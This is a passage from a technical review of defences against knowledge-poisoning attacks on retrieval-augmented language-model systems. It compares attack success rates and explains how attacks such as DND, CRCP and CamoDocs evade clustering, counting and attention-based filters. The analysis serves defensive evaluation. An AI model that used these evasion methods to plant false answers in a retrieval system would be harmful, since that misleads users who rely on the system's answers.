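|---|---|---|---|
| Original PoisonedRAG | 3.8% | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4 | 4.8% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| Rewritten by hand | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

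Rewriting the passages by hand to look like clean text weakened the attack, because RAGuard caught the rewritten passages more often than the originals. The rewriting did not target the passages' similarity to the question, and that similarity may be what RAGuard detected.

DND did much better, although its designers hadn't aimed it at RAGuard. On HotpotQA, with attackers given black-box access to the retriever, Chen and colleagues measured an average attack success rate against RAGuard of 64% for DND and 6% for PoisonedRAG. In the same tests, Adversarial Decoding, an attack that searches for readable text, succeeded on 45% to 55% of questions. Natural wording therefore seems to evade much of what RAGuard measures.

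The two studies may not have tested exactly the same filter. RAGuard's published formula uses a random sample of 1,000 texts to set the limit on a passage's similarity to the question. Nearly all the passages that a retriever picks from millions would exceed that limit, yet Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard removed only 3% to 10% of the benign passages under PoisonedRAG. Their experiments probably used some other limit, and a different team working from the paper could easily have chosen a third limit.

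### When every retrieved passage is poisoned

Chen and colleagues also tested RAGDefender, and their results look nothing like those of its developers. On HotpotQA, with black-box PoisonedRAG, ASR was as follows:

| Answering model | No defence | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 87% |

The filter made almost no difference, even though this attack is not designed to avoid it. Against RAGDefender, DND had the same attack success rate as PoisonedRAG with Llama and Mistral, and a slightly lower one with Qwen.

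The test's design explains most of this. The attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five, so B and K were equal. On HotpotQA, this leaves hardly any benign passages among those retrieved. RAGDefender always keeps at least one passage, and at least three of five for questions that combine several facts. Whatever it keeps is poisoned, and each PoisonedRAG passage can produce the target answer on its own.

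Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that the retriever returns at least one benign passage. This holds in their tests because each set includes the passages that contain the correct answer. Even so, the attack success rate depended on the ratio of poisoned to benign passages. With LLaMA-7B on HotpotQA, it rose from 8% at 1:1 to 82% at 100:1.

Chen and colleagues' results for a different attack support this explanation. Their prompt-injection baseline succeeded on 41% to 59% of questions without a defence but on only 0% to 3% with RAGDefender. If all five retrieved passages had contained the injected instruction, at least one would have remained after filtering, and the attack should sometimes have worked. The retriever probably also returned some benign passages, which the filter could keep.

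The test of RAGDefender's released code in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, described earlier, suggests the same, since the code removed a larger share of the poisoned passages when half of the passages were benign.

Neither design represents ordinary use. Setting B equal to K on a dataset where nearly all the poison is retrieved leaves little or no good evidence for the filter to find. Adding the correct passages to every set guarantees evidence that a real retriever might miss. GuardRAG's tests, with five poisoned passages among ten, lie between the two, but they also fix the proportion of poison in advance.

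TrustRAG's results have a similar problem, because its low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show that it can separate poisoned passages from benign ones. Against PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA, with B and K both equal to five, the ASR was only 2% to 3%. But TrustRAG's thresholds probably allow it to reject both of its groups of passages, and its second stage can then use the model's internal knowledge.

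Independent tests also disagree about how often TrustRAG removes benign passages. When nothing was poisoned, it removed 21% of them on NQ and 33% on HotpotQA in Cheng and colleagues' tests, compared with 15% and 18% in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, Cheng and colleagues' figures rose to 55% and 69%. Settings such as the number of passages retrieved may explain why the two groups' results differ.

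### What 100 questions can show

Most of these tests use 100 questions per dataset. If an attack succeeds on a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an ASR near 30% on 100 questions, this gives the nine-point margin mentioned earlier. With 1,000 questions, as in the CamoDocs tests, the margin would be about three points.

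GuardRAG's rise from 6% to 23% under feedback is too large to be sampling error alone. The six-point difference between TriShieldRAG and no defence on NQ is much less certain, and is not enough to conclude that the defence helps the attacker. Mohanty and colleagues report margins of only 0.8 and 2.5 points for the two NQ rates, but these seem to describe variation between repeated trials, not how much the rates would change with different questions.

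Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't remove this uncertainty. Jiao and colleagues average three runs, which mainly evens out variation in the model's responses. New poisoned passages for the same questions can also change the result, as with the two constructions of DND whose results differed by ten points earlier.

### Chunking and reranking before the filter

In most of the tests so far, the system retrieves poisoned passages exactly as the attacker wrote them. Many deployed systems split documents into shorter pieces, called chunks, and use a reranker to reorder the retrieved chunks by relevance. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how these steps affect an attack.

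With retrieval alone, PoisonedRAG had an attack success rate (ASR) of 84% to 93% across three datasets and six answering models. Adding chunking and reranking, but no filter for poison, reduced its ASR to 12% to 17%. Joint-GCG, an attack optimised for both the retriever and the answering model, still had an ASR of 27% to 37% with chunking and reranking.

Nie and colleagues give two reasons. First, chunking can separate the text that attracts the retriever from the false claim. With chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. Second, rerankers rank passages higher when they answer the question clearly on their own.

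The fall may be smaller in other systems. It probably depends a great deal on the length of the planted documents and the size of the chunks. The five PoisonedRAG passages in the Schmeichel example are each about 200 characters or shorter, and under 300 with the question added, so any of them could fit whole in a 512-character chunk. In the CamoDocs tests, reranking alone left PoisonedRAG with an ASR of 61% to 63% on HotpotQA.

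The same paper, from June 2026, introduces CRCP, an attack whose passages stay relevant and complete after chunking and also score well with rerankers. The attacker uses public models similar to the target's retriever and reranker. CRCP had an ASR of 89% to 96% with chunking and reranking in place. Passages optimised only for retrieval had an ASR of about 15% on NQ.

CRCP isn't designed to avoid clustering, yet its attack success rate was 68% to 79% against TrustRAG and 65% to 79% against SeCon-RAG, far higher than DND's against the same defences. This is surprising because CRCP keeps its chunks close to the question, which limits how far apart they can be.

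One possible explanation is that too few poisoned chunks reached the filter for each question to form a group. The description of the experimental set-up gives neither the poison budget nor the number of chunks that the reranker passed on, so this explanation can't be confirmed or ruled out. The results are weak evidence about clustering, but they show that an attack can defeat these defences without being designed to spread its passages apart.

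Chunking also changes what the poison budget means, because one planted document can become several chunks. If each chunk repeats the false claim, the retriever may return several similar passages from that document. A filter could catch them as a group even though the attacker planted only one document.

### The tests side by side

The table lists the tests by defence, then by what the attacker knew about it. PoisonedRAG, DND and the two GuardRAG attacks were tested on HotpotQA unless the row names another dataset, and PoisonedRAG and DND have black-box access to the retriever. "Three open models" means the average result for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Rows from Chen and colleagues use strict ASR, so small differences from other rows mean little.

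| Defence | Attacker's knowledge of the defence | Attack | Poison budget (B) and retrieval depth (K) | Answering model | ASR without defence | ASR with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardRAG | None | PoisonedRAG | B = 5, K = 10 | Llama-2-13B | 77% | 6% |
| GuardRAG | Principle | Two groups | B = 5, K = 10 | Llama-2-13B | 76% | 6% |
| GuardRAG | Decisions on trial passages | Selection from 15 passages | B = 5, K = 10 | Llama-2-13B | 77% | 23% |
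| RAGDefender | None | PoisonedRAG | B = 5, K = 5 | Three open models | 90% | 92% |
| RAGDefender | Principle | Lower similarity, MS MARCO | Two poisoned per benign passage | Not named | 97% | 15% |
| RAGDefender | Principle | Several false answers, NQ | Ten poisoned per benign passage | Not named | 99% | 18% |
| TrustRAG | None | PoisonedRAG | B = 5, K = 5 | Three open models | 90% | 2% |
| TrustRAG | None | CRCP, average of three datasets | Chunked and reranked | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, averaged | 92% | 73% |
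| TrustRAG | Principle | DND | B = 5, K = 5 | Three open models | 91% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | Principle | DND | B = 5, K = 5 | Three open models | 91% | 26% |
| RAGuard (no clustering) | None | PoisonedRAG | B = 5, K = 5 | Three open models | 90% | 6% |
| RAGuard (no clustering) | None specific to RAGuard | DND | B = 5, K = 5 | Three open models | 91% | 64% |
| TriShieldRAG (no clustering) | None | PoisonedRAG, NQ | B = 5 | Claude, Mistral and Llama panel | 79% | 1% |
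| TriShieldRAG (no clustering) | Signs that the first layer looks for | Changed format, NQ | B = 5 | Claude, Mistral and Llama panel | 56% | 62% |

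## What later checks stop when the filter lets poison through

TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG stop many attacks that get past their clustering filter. In the word-overlap ablation of Divide and Doubt (DND), described earlier, the filter kept 90.5% of the retrieved poisoned passages, but the attack success rate (ASR) was only 43.6%, compared with 93.0% without a defence.

The filter accounts for little of this 49-point difference. It removed about a tenth of the poison, which could prevent attacks on at most about one question in ten, and only if it removed all the poisoned passages for some questions and none for the others. That leaves roughly 40 points for the later checks, in which the answering model compares the remaining passages with one another and with what it already knows.

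### TrustRAG's second stage

TrustRAG's second stage has three steps. The answering model first writes a short passage about the question from memory, or states that it lacks the information. It then condenses this passage and the retrieved ones, grouping information that agrees and leaving out passages that conflict, are irrelevant or resemble instructions. Finally, it receives the condensed evidence beside its own passage, with a warning that the external information may be unreliable, and chooses an answer.

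This works well on the usual benchmarks because the models can answer many of the questions without retrieval. When Zhou and colleagues turned retrieval off, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 70% of the questions on NQ, 75% on MS MARCO and 38% on HotpotQA. GPT-4o correctly answered 76%, 80% and 64% on the same benchmarks.

The effect is clearest when the retrieved passages offer little help. With five poisoned passages planted on NQ and five passages retrieved, Llama's accuracy was 2% without a defence, 67% with the first stage alone and 83% with both. With one planted passage, which the first stage is designed to leave in place, the second stage raised accuracy from 43% to 82%.

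Memory may not explain all of these results. On HotpotQA with five poisoned passages, TrustRAG's accuracy was 67%, far above Llama's 38% without retrieval. Some benign passages may still have reached the model, or TrustRAG's instructions may have drawn more from the model's memory.

### Evidence that the later stage makes the difference

The clustering filter uses its own encoder, so for a given set of passages it removes the same ones whichever model writes the answer. Any difference between answering models must arise after filtering. In Chen and colleagues' HotpotQA tests, the attacker had black-box access to the retriever. Without a defence, DND succeeded on 90% to 92% of questions, depending on the answering model. With TrustRAG, it succeeded on 39% with Llama-3.1-8B, 28% with Qwen2.5-7B and 20% with Mistral-7B. In the CamoDocs tests described earlier, TrustRAG also let through far more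 attacks with GPT-5.4-mini than with Claude-Haiku-4.5.

AstuteRAG, designed by Wang, Wan and colleagues, has no clustering filter. The model writes down what it knows, combines this with the retrieved passages over one or more rounds, and then chooses an answer. Averaged over both datasets and both kinds of access to the retriever, DND's ASR with Qwen2.5-7B was 91.5% without a defence and 47.5% with AstuteRAG. On the same passages, it averaged 33% with TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG. Comparing passages with the model's own knowledge can thus stop nearly half of DND's attacks without any clustering.

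The remaining gap between AstuteRAG and the other two could come from the filter those two use or from differences in instructions. TrustRAG's instructions include discarding passages that look manipulative.

Scoring may also lower the reported attack success rate (ASR). TrustRAG's last step shows the model both its own answer and the retrieved evidence, which makes it more likely to mention both its own answer and the attacker's. Strict ASR counts such responses as failed attacks. Chen and colleagues don't report how often they occurred.

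### SeCon-RAG's conflict check

SeCon-RAG uses the same extraction of entities, intent and relations as its first stage to check whether each retrieved passage fits the question, agrees with the other retrieved passages, and is compatible with the model's own knowledge. The model labels each passage as trustworthy, poisoned, conflicting or irrelevant, and answers from the trustworthy ones.

An attack like DND should pass the first test because its passages are about the question. If most of the retrieved passages are poisoned, it should pass the second too, and the benign passages will appear to be the conflicting ones. The model's own knowledge is then the only remaining check on the false answer.

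Si and colleagues tested the contribution of each stage with Mistral-12B and PoisonedRAG. At the highest poison rate on HotpotQA, the results were:

| Version of SeCon-RAG | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8% | 74% |
| Without the first-stage filter | 25% | 71% |
| Without the conflict check | 56% | 68% |

Removing the conflict check did more damage than removing the filter, even though PoisonedRAG's passages form the kind of tight group that the filter is meant to catch. On NQ, ASR without the conflict check was 47%. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper's main results give a different ASR, 3.6%, for the complete system in what appears to be the same HotpotQA test. But a difference of a few points wouldn't change which removal did more damage.

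### Questions the model can't answer from memory

If the later stage depends on what the model learned in training, it should help less with private documents or recent events. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a benchmark built from invented news events so that the answers can't be in a model's training data. They used 1,157 questions, a collection of 1,440 articles and Llama-3.1-8B. They planted ten poisoned passages per question using the CamoDocs attack, and the system retrieved five passages.

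The table compares NeoQA with HotpotQA. "Removed" is the share of all retrieved passages that TrustRAG discarded. It counts benign and poisoned passages together, so under attack it doesn't measure the removal rate for either type.

| Dataset | System | Attack | Removed | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | No defence | None | 0% | 29.1% | – |
| | No retrieval | None | – | 3.3% | – |
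| | TrustRAG | None | 91.5% | 5.8% | – |
| | TrustRAG | CamoDocs | 55.2% | 9.1% | 23.3% |
| HotpotQA | No defence | None | 0% | 49.1% | – |
| | No retrieval | None | – | 37.2% | – |
| | TrustRAG | None | 12.8% | 43.7% | – |
| | TrustRAG | CamoDocs | 25.5% | 33.8% | 29.1% |

Without an attack, retrieval raised accuracy on NeoQA by 26 percentage points, and TrustRAG preserved less than three of them. On HotpotQA, retrieval added only 12 points, and TrustRAG lowered accuracy by about five, removing almost half of the benefit. That loss is easy to miss in the final score because most of the score came from the model's memory.

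On HotpotQA, TrustRAG's accuracy under attack was 33.8%, lower than the 37.2% the model achieved without retrieval. On NeoQA, its accuracy was higher with the attack than without it. TrustRAG removed fewer passages when some were poisoned, perhaps because the CamoDocs passages broke up groups of similar benign articles.

The ASR was lower on NeoQA (23.3%) than on HotpotQA (29.1%), but this isn't enough to show that the second stage can work without the model's knowledge. Jung and colleagues give no undefended ASR for NeoQA, so it isn't clear how many attacks TrustRAG stopped. Its filter also removed more than twice as large a share of the passages on NeoQA as on HotpotQA. At least two thirds of the NeoQA responses contained neither the correct answer nor the target answer, compared with at least 37% on HotpotQA, so the ASR may be low partly because the model often failed to answer at all.

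### Whether the filter or the second stage loses the evidence

Jung and colleagues also varied the cosine threshold of TrustRAG's filter on NeoQA. Selected results are below, with 0.88 as their default.

| Threshold | Removed, no attack | Accuracy, no attack | Removed, CamoDocs | ASR, CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 97.9% | 4.9% | 76.8% | 9.0% |
| 0.80 | 97.1% | 4.8% | 74.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.88 | 91.5% | 5.8% | 55.2% | 23.3% |
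| 0.90 | 86.8% | 7.7% | 49.7% | 25.2% |
| 0.99 | 63.9% | 12.6% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

Even with a similarity threshold of 0.99, which only nearly identical passages should exceed, TrustRAG removed almost two thirds of the benign passages. The word-overlap test may be the cause, since several articles about one invented event probably share names and phrases.

These figures also help to separate the two stages. If *A* is the accuracy with TrustRAG, the share of retrieval's benefit that remains is

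$$\frac{A - 3.3}{29.1 - 3.3}.$$

At the default threshold, this share is about 10%, and the filter kept 9% of the passages. At a threshold of 0.99, both figures are 36%. Accuracy therefore fell roughly in proportion to the passages removed, which suggests that the filter caused most of the loss and that the second stage discarded little of the true evidence that reached it.

This is good for accuracy but bad for security, because a model that accepts true statements about unfamiliar events will probably accept false ones too. An ASR of 25% is also concerning on this benchmark because the model answered only 29% of questions correctly with clean evidence and no defence, so CamoDocs obtained the false answer almost as often as clean evidence produced the right one. Jung and colleagues didn't test the second stage with the filter switched off, which would show directly how well the model's checks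 work on unfamiliar facts.

### RobustRAG: separate answers, then a count

RobustRAG, by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), gives the model one passage at a time, so that a poisoned passage can't influence how the model reads the others, and then combines the separate answers. It doesn't depend on the model's knowledge or on how similar the passages are. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, the system extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that recur, and the model writes its final answer from them.

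If *n* of the passages produce an answer at all, a keyword must appear in at least

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

of those answers to survive. Chen and colleagues used α = 0.3 and β = 3. If all five retrieved passages produce an answer, μ is 1.5, so a keyword must appear in two answers. A false answer found in only one passage then drops out.

The design supports a formal guarantee because each poisoned passage can add at most one to any keyword's count. If the attacker controls no more than a stated number of passages, the system can calculate the worst effect they could have on the final answer. According to Jung and colleagues, the guarantee assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned.

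At a retrieval depth of five, the protection can fail well below that limit. Suppose that, for the earlier question about the *Mission: Impossible* theme, two passages name Lalo Schifrin, one poisoned passage names John Williams, and two don't mention the composer. Only three passages produce an answer, so μ is 0.9 and "John Williams" survives with a single vote. The model then has to choose between the two names. With two poisoned passages, the false name always survives, because μ can't exceed 1.5.

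Questions that need several passages make this worse, since a benign passage read alone often can't answer them. Jung and colleagues' results fit this explanation. CorruptRAG, which plants a single passage, succeeded against RobustRAG 51% to 74% of the time on HotpotQA, depending on the model, compared with 28% to 55% on NQ and 20% to 39% on MS MARCO. Divide-and-Vote's plain majority vote reduced CorruptRAG's success rate on HotpotQA to between 17% and 22%.

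Reading passages separately also takes more computation and loses correct answers. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG made 11 calls to the model per question and took about 12 times as long as an undefended system, while TrustRAG and AstuteRAG made three calls and took about twice as long. With no poison, GPT-4o's accuracy on NQ fell from 76% to 45% with RobustRAG. RobustRAG may therefore lower ASR partly by giving fewer usable answers of any kind.

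### ReliabilityRAG: the largest set without contradictions

ReliabilityRAG, by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), treats the retrieved passages as points in a graph and links any two that contradict each other. It then looks for the largest set of passages with no links between them, known as a maximum independent set, and the model answers from that set. Between sets of similar size, the method favors passages from more reliable sources, and it can infer reliability from a passage's position in the search results.

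ReliabilityRAG's guarantee, like RobustRAG's, holds only if the number of poisoned passages stays within a limit. It also depends on detecting contradictions between passages accurately, since a missed contradiction could let a poisoned passage join the benign set.

A simple case shows what the limit means in practice. Suppose *m* poisoned passages agree with one another, *b* benign passages give the correct answer, and *u* others contradict neither side. The two candidate sets have sizes

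$$m + u \quad\text{and}\quad b + u,$$

so the poisoned set wins whenever *m* is greater than *b*. The irrelevant passages count equally for both sides. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control most of the retrieved passages, only more than the number that openly support the correct answer. Two poisoned passages could defeat one correct passage even if two more benign passages were present. If the numbers are equal, the preference for highly ranked passages may favour the attacker, whose passages are written to rank well.

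### What happens when every slot is poisoned

Chen and colleagues set both the poison budget and the retrieval depth to five, and DND's passages filled nearly every slot on HotpotQA. Defenses therefore can't assume that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned. Every separate answer that RobustRAG collects is likely to contain the false claim, and ReliabilityRAG finds no contradictions to remove because the poisoned passages all agree.

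The table gives strict ASR averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, for an attacker with black-box access to the retriever. Each cell lists PoisonedRAG first and DND second.

| Defence | HotpotQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0%, 90.7% | 89.7%, 87.7% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 92.7%, 92.3% | 91.7%, 90.7% |
| RobustRAG | 68.3%, 69.7% | 49.7%, 44.7% |
| AstuteRAG | 48.0%, 63.0% | 32.3%, 37.7% |
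| TrustRAG | 2.3%, 29.0% | 4.0%, 18.3% |

For individual models on HotpotQA, DND's ASR was 91% to 93% against ReliabilityRAG, 61% to 76% against RobustRAG and 61% to 66% against AstuteRAG.

DND had almost no advantage over PoisonedRAG against ReliabilityRAG or RobustRAG on HotpotQA, and was slightly less effective on NQ. This is expected because both defences count the answers that passages support, so five tightly grouped passages contribute as many votes as five dispersed ones. The high success rates are therefore evidence that the poisoned passages outnumbered the good ones, not that dispersal defeated the defences.

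On NQ, the attacker filled between three and four of the five slots on average, so more benign passages reached the system than on HotpotQA. RobustRAG did better as a result, but ReliabilityRAG didn't, since the poisoned passages still formed the largest consistent set. ReliabilityRAG's ASR was slightly higher than with no defence, perhaps because it removed the few benign passages that disagreed, though a difference this small could also be due to chance.

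Against AstuteRAG, DND's ASR on HotpotQA was 15 points higher than PoisonedRAG's, even though AstuteRAG has no similarity filter to evade. The difference was largest with Llama-3.1-8B, at 28 points. One possible explanation is that passages that differ in style and reasoning look like independent support for the false answer. DND's doubting passage may also lower the model's confidence in what it learned in training. Chen and colleagues don't separate these effects for AstuteRAG.

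### The effect of planting more passages

Zhou and colleagues tested the counting methods more fairly by varying the number of planted passages while keeping the retrieval depth at five. They used Llama-3.1-8B as the answering model and PoisonedRAG passages without the repeated question. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) with one and five planted passages.

| Defence | NQ: one passage | NQ: five passages | HotpotQA: one passage | HotpotQA: five passages |
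|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 98% | 81% | 99% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 83% | 50% | 89% |
| AstuteRAG | 11% | 29% | 16% | 41% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 9% | 2% | 18% | 4% |

The attack success rate against RobustRAG on NQ rose from 27% with one planted passage to 46% with two and 63% with three. The rise at two is consistent with the rule that two matching answers are enough for a keyword to survive.

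AstuteRAG also became less reliable as the number of false passages increased, but by much less, because the model's own knowledge doesn't change with that number. TrustRAG did better against five false passages than against one because its filter removes groups of similar passages. The table omits MS MARCO because AstuteRAG's published results on it for this model are identical to InstructRAG's on HotpotQA, which is probably a copying error.

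### The Attention-Variance Filter

The Attention-Variance Filter, introduced in *Through the Stealth Lens*, looks for passages with an unusually strong effect on the response. As a language model writes, it assigns attention weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. The filter adds up the weights for each passage and converts the totals to shares. If the shares vary too much, it removes the passage with the highest share and checks the rest again.

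The reasoning is that a few poisoned passages can control the answer only by standing out from the benign ones. The filter can catch even a lone poisoned passage because it doesn't rely on poisoned passages resembling one another, but it does rely on there being few of them. If all five retrieved passages support the same answer, the model may spread its attention fairly evenly, and the filter may remove nothing. The filter could also remove the best evidence if a single correct passage among irrelevant ones receives most of the attention.

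The Attention-Variance Filter's designers tested it against attacks that adjust passages to draw less attention, and these attacks succeeded up to 35% of the time. InceptionRAG, which splits the false claim between two passages, also succeeded on most NQ questions against an attention-based defence. An attacker can therefore make each passage less influential without weakening the conclusion the model draws from them together. Chen and colleagues didn't test DND against the Attention-Variance Filter.

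### Matching the check to the attack

An attacker who plants only one passage avoids clustering but can be outvoted. Divide-and-Vote and RobustRAG suit this case best when several benign passages can each answer the question. The Attention-Variance Filter also suits it if the false passage draws more attention than the correct ones.

Planting more copies of a strong passage doesn't necessarily help the attacker. When Jung and colleagues increased CorruptRAG's budget on HotpotQA from one passage to ten, its attack success rate against TrustRAG with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 30.0% to 8.3%, because the added passages formed a tighter group. To get the votes of several passages without forming such a group, an attacker has to disperse the passages, and then faces the counting methods.

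Those methods can stop dispersed passages as well as similar ones if enough correct passages are present. Retrieving more than twice as many passages as the attacker can plant would keep the poison in the minority. For example, if the attacker can plant five passages and the system retrieves 15, at most a third could be poisoned. But ReliabilityRAG would need at least five of the ten benign passages to support the correct answer. On NQ, rarely more than two or three of the top five do, and lower-ranked passages are less likely to.

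Checks against the model's own knowledge can work against one poisoned passage or many, so they are the most flexible option when the model knows the answer. The single-passage attacks suggest that these checks are weaker against passages that describe a recent change. For private documents and new events, the model has to rely on the retrieved evidence, so the counting methods work better if the collection contains several correct sources that the attacker doesn't control.
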